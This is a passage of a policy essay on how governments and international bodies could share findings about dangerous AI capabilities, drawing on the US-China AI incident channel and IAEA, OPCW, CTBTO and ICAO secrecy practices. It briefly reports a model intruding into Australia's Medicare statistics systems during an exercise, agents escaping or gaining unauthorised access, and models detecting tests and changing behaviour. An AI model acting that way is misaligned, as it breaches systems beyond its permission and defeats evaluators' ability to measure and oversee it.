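None of these routes connects the United States and China, which together build most frontier models, but in September 2026 the two countries announced one that might. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that the concerns behind the system included cyber attacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

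The White House announced the channel on 25 September, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese statement to "AI incidents", but the two sides probably mean the same thing, because SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

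The channel is for emergencies and does not commit either side to wider cooperation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to VietNamNet, Trump said that the United States would not share its AI advances, because a country so far ahead has no reason to, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject.

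Neither government has said what counts as an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports suggestions from several experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

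These definitions would lead to very different numbers of calls. Under Triolo's, an agent that accidentally accessed a minor Chinese website might require one, while Chan's would exclude almost everything except a disaster. In Thurnherr's framework, definitions of an AI incident are among the safest things to share, and agreeing on them would make an international reporting system easier to set up. The US and China have announced the system before agreeing on these definitions.

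Triolo also told VOA that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, since it can't share incidents it doesn't know about. He thought the channel would need technical staff and would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. If an American official explained exactly how an agent had escaped, the explanation could give China an attack method and might also reveal how the US had detected the escape. If the official gave too little detail, the Chinese side might not believe that the intrusion was an accident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a similar warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack without shared criteria and a common understanding of how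 to respond.

As announced, the channel would not clearly cover the power-grid finding, because the finding describes what a model could do if misused, not an incident that has happened. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would be useful, but it would not give Beijing the findings of any American test. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing before release.

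Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI and that the US had not yet published its own account. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

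Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, what they would have to report, or what the other side should do after an alert. By late November, neither government had publicly reported using it. This is weak evidence that the channel is unused, because the two sides could exchange alerts confidentially.

Nothing in the published texts would oblige American or Chinese officials to tell a third country if they learned through the channel that a model had entered its systems. An intrusion of this kind occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

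## How the nuclear, chemical and test-ban organisations protect secrets

For decades, governments that distrust one another have let international inspectors see technical secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do not make or keep chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Most states, including the United States and China, take part in all three. In each, a technical secretariat of permanent expert staff gathers the information, and member states decide how to respond.

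The IAEA shares little of what its inspectors see with most of its members. The OPCW sends all its members a good deal of classified information, and the CTBTO gives its signatories nearly everything it collects.

### What states give the IAEA, and who sees it

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections under a standard agreement, which the IAEA published in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency, along with information about the design of its plants. Inspectors check the accounts against what they can count and measure. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs.

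A government that considers a plant's design especially sensitive can have IAEA staff read the drawings on the state's premises instead of sending a copy to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The state must keep the drawings available for further examination. The United States offers companies a similar option. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to send its information to the IAEA. If the commission agrees, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the information. The company must request this specifically, because information that is too sensitive to make public may still be safe to send to the IAEA. In deciding, the NRC considers the IAEA's own duty to protect commercial secrets.

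Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. Paragraph 5 of the standard agreement bars the agency as a whole from passing what it learns from inspections to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific details to the Board of Governors and to staff who need them for their duties, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It may also publish summary information about the material it inspects if the Board so decides and the states concerned agree.

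The IAEA's Board has 35 members, out of about 180 in the agency. Under the Statute, ten seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and others go to the most advanced member of each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the rest. The IAEA is therefore a universal body that sends its confidential details to a much smaller group, in which the leading nuclear powers always have a seat.

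States can also weaken inspections considerably, without breaking any rule, by rejecting inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector, and the state can withdraw that consent later. The agency must then propose someone else, although its Board can step in if repeated refusals impede inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it.

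### Managed access

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked material that states had declared, and they missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can accept in addition to their standard agreements. By the end of 2025, 144 states had brought a protocol into force (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Twelve more had signed one but not yet brought it into force, including Iran, which signed in 2003.

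A state under the protocol declares much more, including every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can look around, use radiation detectors and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

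Such visits could expose many things that have nothing to do with weapons, so Article 7 of the protocol provides for managed access, which lets inspectors check what they need to without seeing unrelated secrets. A state can request it to protect commercial information, to meet safety or security rules, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. The arrangement must still let the agency obtain "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared material or activity at the site.

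Brazil, which has not accepted the protocol, reached a similar compromise in 2004. It kept the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels, saying it wanted to protect its technology. After months of dispute, the IAEA agreed that inspectors would see the connecting pipes and valves but not the whole machines. They could still check how much uranium went in and came out, which was what they needed to know.

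Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to have a strict secrecy regime, with conditions of employment for staff and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approves this regime and reviews it periodically, so governments on the Board can tighten the rules without renegotiating every agreement.

### What IAEA members learn

The technical result of an ordinary inspection is a quantity called "material unaccounted for". The agency starts with the stock at the last count, adds what has arrived and subtracts what has left. This gives the book inventory, from which it subtracts the stock that inspectors and operators now measure:

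material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. Its books should show 550. If the closing measurement is 549.2, 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the measurement error is 1.5 kilograms either way, the plant may have lost nothing. The difference is also far below the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb.

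The agency has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount. At a large plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

Under the protocol, the agency has 60 days to tell the inspected state what its inspectors did. If they were looking into a question or an inconsistency, the agency reports the result within 30 days of establishing it. It gives the state its overall conclusions once a year.

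Other governments usually learn much less. The Board receives a confidential annual report on inspections in all countries, and the public gets a summary of the report's conclusions. A member state that is not on the Board therefore cannot normally see the measurements behind a favourable conclusion about its neighbour.

The director general gives the Board far more detail in a serious dispute. His reports on Iran have included the size and enrichment level of its uranium stock. If the agency cannot verify that a state has kept its material out of weapons, the Board can report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Board's June 2025 finding that Iran was in breach came years after the underlying violations.

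### How the OPCW classifies and shares information

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to declare any chemical weapons it has and any industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals. Unlike the nuclear agreements, it applies the same rules to every member and covers both military and civil sites.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the convention's rules on secrecy. Information is confidential if the state it concerns marks it so, or if the director-general judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the convention. The organisation classifies information at three levels, from lowest to highest "OPCW Restricted", "OPCW Protected" and "OPCW Highly Protected". Member states approved a revised classification system, along with the procedures for releasing information and dealing with breaches, in a formal decision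 (OPCW, 2017).

The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) bases the choice of level mainly on how much damage disclosure could do to a state, a company, an individual or the organisation itself, and how much of an advantage it could give whoever received the information. An industrial recipe might score high on both, because its owner would lose money and a competitor would gain.

Governments worked on the OPCW's secrecy rules before the organisation existed. Its Preparatory Commission assembled a draft policy that already included procedures for handling breaches and settling disputes, so states knew how inspectors would treat their secrets before they let any inspectors in.

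Secretariat staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and each job description specifies the level of access. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and a general duty not to disclose confidential information also continues after they leave.

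Other rules limit how much sensitive information reaches The Hague, where the OPCW is based. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it is unrelated to the convention. Photographs and plans that they need only for one plant can stay locked up there. As far as possible, the secretariat also stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from.

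The convention also provides for managed access during challenge inspections, in which one member asks the OPCW to inspect another at short notice. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for substances on the convention's lists, so that inspectors can detect a nerve agent without learning the other ingredients of a company's product. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the OPCW has practised these methods in exercises but never used them in a real dispute between members.

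The OPCW shares more with its members than the IAEA does. It routinely gives every member the declarations of all the others, because each needs them to judge whether the rest are keeping their promises. It also sends members general reports on its inspection results. A government that receives classified information must protect it at the level the OPCW has set and, if asked, explain how it does so.

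Reports on individual inspections are more restricted and may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Where necessary, the secretariat converts them into what the annex calls "less sensitive forms" before they are shared beyond the inspected state. An intelligence agency's tearline serves the same purpose, but here a treaty assigns the task to international staff.

If there are signs of a leak, or a member alleges one, the OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. When a breach involves both a member state and the organisation, the case goes to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regional groups. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret this way could not claim compensation from it.

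### The Salisbury report

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. It asked the OPCW to check the identification. OPCW staff took their own environmental samples and drew blood from the Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill. Laboratories the OPCW had approved in advance analysed the samples.

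On 12 April the OPCW published a short summary confirming Britain's identification of the chemical and adding that it was very pure. The summary did not name the chemical, describe its structure or identify who had used it. The name and structure were in the full report, which was classified but available to all of the convention's more than 190 members, including Russia. Britain had asked the OPCW to publish the summary and share the full report with members. The annex allows the organisation to release information with the consent of the state it concerns, so Britain could agree to publication without a vote among the members.

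The public learned that an independent body supported Britain's claim. Every government, whether or not it was an ally of Britain, received the same report with the full identification. Governments with their own chemists could compare the identification with what those chemists knew, while the others had to rely on the laboratories.

The arrangement did not settle the political dispute. Two days after the summary appeared, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. He said he was quoting confidential information from the laboratory. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to check the quality of the analysis, and had nothing to do with Salisbury. The organisation had to disclose part of its method to answer a selective leak. Evaluators of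 AI models could face the same problem, since anyone could quote a few lines from a long transcript to make the conclusion look false.

The secrecy was also partly temporary. In November 2019 members added several families of Novichok agents to the convention's public list of banned chemicals. They could not realistically ban companies from making these substances without describing them. A government that wanted companies to block a dangerous AI capability would also have to tell them something about it.

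### Open data at the CTBTO

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of these ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, a preparatory commission, usually called the CTBTO, has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

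The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to any of the treaty's more than 180 signatories that wants them. The centre reports where and when an event happened and how strong it was, but under the treaty, governments make the final judgement about what it was.

North Korea's test of 12 February 2013 shows how this works. Signatories had a first estimate of its location, time and strength in little more than an hour. The signals looked like those of an explosion but could not prove that it was nuclear. A Japanese station did not detect radioactive gases consistent with the test until 55 days later. Governments condemned North Korea without waiting for that evidence, and the secretariat did not have to accuse anybody.

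A government without its own seismologists mostly has to accept the centre's analysis without checking it, so the centre trains specialists from poorer countries. But equal access is easier to grant when the data contain few secrets. Seismic data do not reveal how to build a bomb, and no company owns them.

An open data system also depends on states continuing to send data. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile range near Nyonoksa killed several nuclear specialists. The CTBTO confirmed that some Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting within days of the explosion. Their operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. No one has proven that Moscow ordered the interruption. Because the treaty is not in force, the CTBTO also cannot send inspectors to investigate a suspected test.

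### Leaks, espionage and accusations

The most damaging abuse of an international inspection happened outside these three organisations, at the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments to lend and pay its experts and to supply intelligence. Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying.

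The accusation was partly true. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on inspection teams. Later press reports, also citing unnamed officials, described a US operation that used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any country. It is plausible that the US used this intelligence to choose targets for the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, but officials have never fully confirmed this.

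UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and never returned. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted on giving them no information in return. AI evaluators would find this rule hard to follow, because agencies that contribute to a threat model will usually want to see the results.

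The evidence for Iran's accusations against the IAEA is much weaker. Iranian officials have claimed since at least 2012 that the agency passed secrets to Iran's enemies, including the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. In June 2025 they said that captured Israeli documents proved that Grossi had cooperated with Israel. The IAEA rejected the charges, and no independent evidence has confirmed them. The attackers also had other sources, including a public UN sanctions list that had named two of their targets, Fereydoun Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, since 2007.

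But news agencies regularly quote confidential IAEA reports on Iran within hours of the agency sending them to member governments. The leaks could come from any of those governments or from somebody in the secretariat. In 2012 hackers published contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA, and the agency confirmed that they had come from one of its old servers. These incidents show that the agency's secrecy is imperfect, but they are not evidence that its staff helped assassins. The accusation that they did helped Iran justify suspending cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the US had attacked its nuclear sites.

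The attempt to hack the OPCW is better documented. On 13 April 2018, the day after the Salisbury summary appeared, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The car was parked at a hotel beside the OPCW building. The Netherlands expelled the men. In October it published photographs, passport details and data from the seized devices that identified them as officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. American prosecutors charged all four the same month. Russia called the trip routine, and no court has tried the case. The Dutch government said it had stopped the operation before they entered the OPCW's network.

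As an OPCW member, Russia was already entitled to the full Salisbury report. The hackers could have been looking for information the report would not contain, such as staff emails or details of the OPCW's inquiry into a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. A member may therefore try to break in even though it receives the findings, so sharing findings more widely would not remove the need for good security.

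Insiders can also break confidentiality rules. In 2019 an engineer's internal assessment that disputed part of the OPCW's conclusions about Douma appeared online. An investigation for the director-general found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations. The inspectors' supporters regard them as whistleblowers, while the OPCW stands by its Douma report. AI evaluators also disagree about what a test shows, and a body that treats every internal objection as secret makes leaks more likely.

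### Measuring uranium and testing a model

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" take the nuclear agency as their model. Many object to the comparison because AI has far more uses than a bomb, private companies build it, and it is hard to detect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that such differences do not make the comparison useless. Knowing why a nuclear method would fail for AI is also useful. It helps to ask which parts of managed access and classified reports depend on inspectors examining something physical.

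Rost argues that nuclear inspectors do not have to be as skilled as the people they inspect, but that evaluators of AI capabilities do. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium without knowing how to build a bomb, whereas getting a model to show its full ability to attack networks takes a good deal of hacking skill.

This is only partly right. An official who knows little about hacking can confirm from the software's record that an attack succeeded, so hacking expertise matters mostly when the model fails and someone has to decide whether it really lacks the ability. Nuclear inspectors cannot easily prove an absence either, as they learned in Iraq. But they have since gained environmental sampling, in which a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that a state never declared. AI testers have no such trace to look for when they fail to bring out a capability.

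Unlike uranium, an AI model can react to inspection. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy and changed their behaviour. A model's score also depends on the test setup, whereas a kilogram is the same in every country. An international body could check a state's plutonium accounts with a standard instrument, but to check a claim that a model is safe, it would need people able to run the evaluation themselves.

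### When the finding is the hazard

Nuclear inspectors can report that 0.8 kilograms of plutonium are unaccounted for without helping anyone build a bomb. The dangerous knowledge in an inspection, such as the design of a centrifuge, is separate from the finding, so managed access can conceal it without obscuring the finding. In a cyber evaluation, the method is part of the proof, so hiding the method would also hide some of the proof.

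The OPCW's experience is closer to this problem, because the identity of the Salisbury poison was both the finding and sensitive information. The OPCW published its conclusion and classified the details, much as an institute could publish a sentence about a model and send governments a technical summary. But as far as the public summary shows, the full report added only the chemical's name and structure, which fall well short of a method for making it. Anyone using that information would still have needed a laboratory, ingredients and considerable skill, whereas someone who obtained working attack code might need only a computer. The Salisbury case is therefore a good precedent for sending all governments a technical summary, but a poor one for sending them transcripts.

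A lack of trust also limits how much detail governments share in the nuclear field. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Cooperation on complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Simple safety advice was easier to share. This fits what happened in 2026, when the American and Chinese governments were ready to discuss testing practices but said nothing about exchanging results.

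### Managed access to a model

Several inspection methods have a plausible counterpart in AI testing.

| Method | Nuclear or chemical inspection | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documents on site | Inspectors read design drawings on the state's premises | Testers work at the developer's offices, and the weights stay on its computers |
| Check what goes in and out | Brazil hid its centrifuges but allowed checks on the uranium | Testers see prompts and answers, but not the weights |
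| Limit what the instrument reports | The analyser shows only whether listed chemicals are present | Grading software shows only how many attempts succeeded |
| Let the host refuse an inspector | The agency proposes another | The developer's government rejects a tester, and the body proposes another |

The first two are already common, since most outside evaluators use models that run on the developer's computers. The limited instrument is attractive because a foreign government could learn the success rate without receiving an attack method. But someone still has to read the transcripts for signs of cheating or a faulty test. A small team with clearance could do this and report only its conclusion. Other governments would then have to trust the team as well as the software.

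A government's right to refuse testers would do more harm in AI evaluation than it does in nuclear inspection. If only a few dozen people outside the companies can run a demanding cyber evaluation, a government could reject several of the best on security grounds and leave a team likely to miss something. Iran's removal of experienced inspectors caused the IAEA serious trouble even though it had hundreds of others.

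AI testing also involves secrets on both sides. A nuclear inspector's measuring methods are mostly well known, so only the inspected state has much to hide. An AI evaluator may arrive with private tasks and a threat model based on classified intelligence. If the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer could copy the tasks and later train on them. If it runs on the evaluator's computers, the model's weights have to leave the company. A neutral facility with secure hardware might solve both problems, but both sides would have to trust whoever ran it.

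### Companies and the countries that host them

The chemical convention shows that international inspectors can enter private companies and protect what they see there. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Companies must accept them under national laws that the convention requires. No comparable treaty covers frontier models, so outside the EU an AI company can usually refuse inspection. An AI company also has more to lose, because a copy of a model's weights is most of the product, while an inspector at a chemical plant may learn a recipe but cannot take the factory. If an AI treaty followed the OPCW in excluding liability for leaks, the developer would bear the loss. Developers would probably demand insurance or a government guarantee before handing over weights.

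The IAEA is a weaker precedent for the countries that matter most in AI. Its standard agreement is for states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, chose which measures of the Additional Protocol they would accept. Under the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, each of them identifies the measures that would help prevent proliferation and fit its treaty obligations. Even states without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. They must tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but the agency gets no classified knowledge of the activity.

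If governments copied these arrangements for AI, the United States and China, which build most frontier models, could exempt whatever they considered important to national security. They might exempt the models most capable of cyber attack, which their intelligence agencies would want to use. The chemical convention has no separate category for the leading powers, and both countries have accepted it. But by the 1990s most major governments were willing to give up chemical weapons, while neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to give up advanced AI.

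## Whether universal membership rules out sharing dangerous-capability findings

The IAEA and the OPCW admit nearly every state and still keep secrets. Even so, there is a serious argument that a body open to all states could never share findings about dangerous AI capabilities:

1. A finding is useful to another government only if it includes details that are hazardous or belong to the developer.
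2. A universal body has to give all its members the same information.
3. Some members are rivals of the country that supplied the finding, and others will let it leak.
4. Governments and developers that hold such findings will therefore keep them back.

If this is right, hiring experts would not help a universal body, because nobody would send it anything worth sharing. If Britain reported a finding like the one about the simulated electricity company to a body with 193 equal members, Russia and China would get the details at the same time as Ghana.

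### How much detail a useful finding needs

Taking the dangerous parts out of a finding can make it worthless. Governments often remove sources and methods from intelligence before they share it. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), a study of how international organisations handle sensitive information, Carnegie and Carson argue that recipients may then lack the details they need to act and cannot judge whether the claim is true. The supplier usually has a stake in the outcome, so recipients have reason to suspect manipulation. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union the input costs of Korean companies, saying that competitors could exploit them. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a commercial secret or hiding evidence against itself. Other governments would have the same doubt about a developer that withheld the transcripts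 of a cyber evaluation.

But these examples are about proving that somebody broke a rule. A warning needs much less detail, and acting on one often improves security even if it was exaggerated. Findings therefore need dangerous detail to convince a sceptical government or let others repeat a test, but they can usually tell people how to defend themselves without it.

Even sharing only a conclusion can do some harm. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations of nuclear rules can weaken those rules, partly because other states then feel more threatened. Similarly, news that one country's model can break into power grids might make other governments want such a model. That risk is probably worth taking when the model is about to go on sale, since those governments will soon find out anyway. The risk is harder to justify if a government plans to keep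 the model to itself.

### Whether all members must receive the same information

The political scientist Robert Keohane, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, wrote in 1984 that international organisations must make information available "more or less equally to all members". A government that receives less than its neighbour may suspect that the organisation is working against it, and will be less willing to pay for the organisation or follow its advice. The CTBTO comes close to Keohane's ideal.

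Many international organisations do not share all their information with every member. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of the 106 organisations they studied had some process for protecting sensitive information, though an organisation can keep information from the public and still give it to every member, as the OPCW did with its Salisbury report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, is a stronger counterexample because it gives some members more access than others.

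ICAO has audited its members' aviation security since 2002. It publishes the results of its separate safety audits but keeps security results confidential because they could help attackers. The full report goes only to the audited state's aviation security authority and to ICAO staff who need it, according to ICAO's *Increased Disclosure of Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP) Audit Results* (2012). Other members see two charts, one showing how well the state's oversight system works and the other showing how closely the state follows international standards.

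A faster procedure applies when auditors find a failure that puts flights at immediate risk, such as poor baggage screening. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* sets out the steps. A committee reviews the finding, and if it agrees, the state receives the details in writing within 15 days of the audit debriefing. The state then has at most 15 days to deal with the problem. If it doesn't, ICAO tells all members that the state has an unresolved security concern, but not what the concern is.

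The World Health Organization, another universal body, receives outbreak reports from its members under the International Health Regulations, which restrict when it can make those reports public. WHO (2016) explains that the rules are meant to encourage states to share information before an outbreak becomes an international emergency.

Universal membership therefore does not require equal access, though governments could write equal access into the treaty for an AI body. They may find unequal access harder to accept for AI than for aviation. ICAO audits every member, so each has an interest in keeping its own weaknesses from the others. Findings about frontier models would mostly concern models from two countries, so most governments would be asked to respect secrecy that does not protect them.

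### Rivals and leaks

Unlike a club, a universal body cannot leave out governments it distrusts. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that wants the IAEA's Board to act against a country's nuclear programme. Washington might trust only Britain and Australia with the raw intelligence, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. Thurnherr adds that a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the information.

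A short calculation illustrates this. Suppose n recipients hold a finding and each has a probability p of leaking it. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so if they act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. Then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are invented.

| Who holds the finding | n | p | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
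| Ten governments | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| All UN members | 193 | 1% | 86% |
| A secretariat of 60 people | 60 | 0.1% | 6% |

The figure for each member of the secretariat is lower because it covers one person, while a government's figure covers everyone there who reads the finding. If ten people in each government read it and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, that government's risk is about 1%. Sending the finding to every UN member would then give it 1,930 readers, compared with 60 in the secretariat. The same 193-member organisation could therefore face an 86% or a 6% risk of a leak, depending on how many people hold the finding. On these numbers, a universal body that confined the finding to its secretariat would be safer than a club that sent it to ten governments.

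The formula wrongly treats leaks as independent. If ten governments read the finding on one shared server, and the only danger is a 1% chance that hackers break in, the total risk is 1%, not 9.6%. Recipients also differ in how careful they are. A club with nine very careful members at 0.1% and one careless member at 20% has a 21% chance of a leak, almost all of it from the careless one. The secretariat's 0.1% may be far too low if a foreign intelligence service targets its staff, and a place that stores findings from many countries is an obvious target. The risk also accumulates with each finding, so after 20 findings the chance that the 60-person secretariat had leaked at least one would be about 70%.

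The most important omission is that a rival entitled to read the finding can see it without a leak. If China is a member and every member receives the full record, China will see the finding however careful the other members are. This is the strongest reason for the US to prefer a club, and China could make the same argument about findings on its own models.

Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still use the systems, which keep out almost everyone else. This level of secrecy would be tolerable for an attack method that a major power could work out for itself but a criminal group could not. It would be much less tolerable for a developer's design secrets, because a rival power is the most likely to use them.

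### Whether suppliers would hold back

Governments often withhold information that an international body could use. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but chose not to publish them. In the 1990s it helped set up and fund the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but at first refused to share intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. It had reason to be careful, because when Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders learned that they were being watched and had the graves destroyed.

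The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal persuaded the United States to share more intelligence by protecting it better. It held more hearings in private and used some intelligence only as a lead to other evidence. The additional intelligence helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes this case and reports a similar effect at the IAEA, which received more intelligence from governments after it improved its protection. Governments' reluctance to share therefore depends partly on how an organisation handles secrets, which the organisation can change.

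But in these cases governments were mostly sharing information about others. Carnegie and Carson expect a government to withhold information that would harm it or its allies, even from an organisation with excellent security. For the US government, a finding about an American model is information about one of its own companies. Britain also has a reason to protect the United States, because its access to American models depends on that alliance. Even an AI body with perfect confidentiality might therefore receive many American findings about Chinese models, few about American ones, and almost nothing from China about its own.

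This prediction may be too pessimistic about warnings. No international rule forbids companies from building a model that is good at hacking, so a finding about one is not an accusation in the way that evidence of a secret nuclear plant is. The developer's home government may also gain from warning others. American companies depend on foreign banks, ports and electricity suppliers, so the US would benefit if those fixed their weaknesses before an attack, though it would gain much less from handing over full transcripts.

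### Designs that separate membership from access

The simplest way to admit every state without sharing all the findings with every state is to let only the secretariat hold them. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault. A government gives sensitive material to a few named officials, who check it against other evidence and send the members their own conclusion. Those officials, and anyone who breaks into their computers, can still see the whole record. Members have to trust the officials to be competent, impartial and discreet. Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that smaller organisations with a narrow task handle secrets better than large ones, so a UN testing office would probably be safer as a specialised agency with its own computer systems than as a unit of the Secretariat in New York.

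Tiered disclosure gives members different amounts of detail, which need not depend on how friendly they are with each other. An ICAO member that receives help with its security can show its full audit report to the countries helping it, and an AI body could likewise send more detail to countries whose power grids use the vulnerable equipment. Each tier still exposes its contents to the members who receive it. The distribution list also reveals information, since anyone who sees that five countries received an urgent warning can guess where the weakness is. Members also have to trust whoever assigns the tiers. A supplier that assigns them alone can put embarrassing findings in the most restricted tier, which is a good reason to give the job to a committee.

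A body can also send every member its conclusions without the methods. An AI body could copy ICAO's deadline by giving a developer 15 days to strengthen its safeguards and then telling all members if the danger remained. This would reveal that the danger exists and, if the body named the model, show criminals which one to try. Members would see none of the evidence, so they would have to trust the testers' judgment. A government warned about poor screening at a foreign airport can screen arriving passengers again without knowing what went wrong. But an electricity company warned about a dangerous model needs to know what to look for, so the body would have to send advice with its conclusion.

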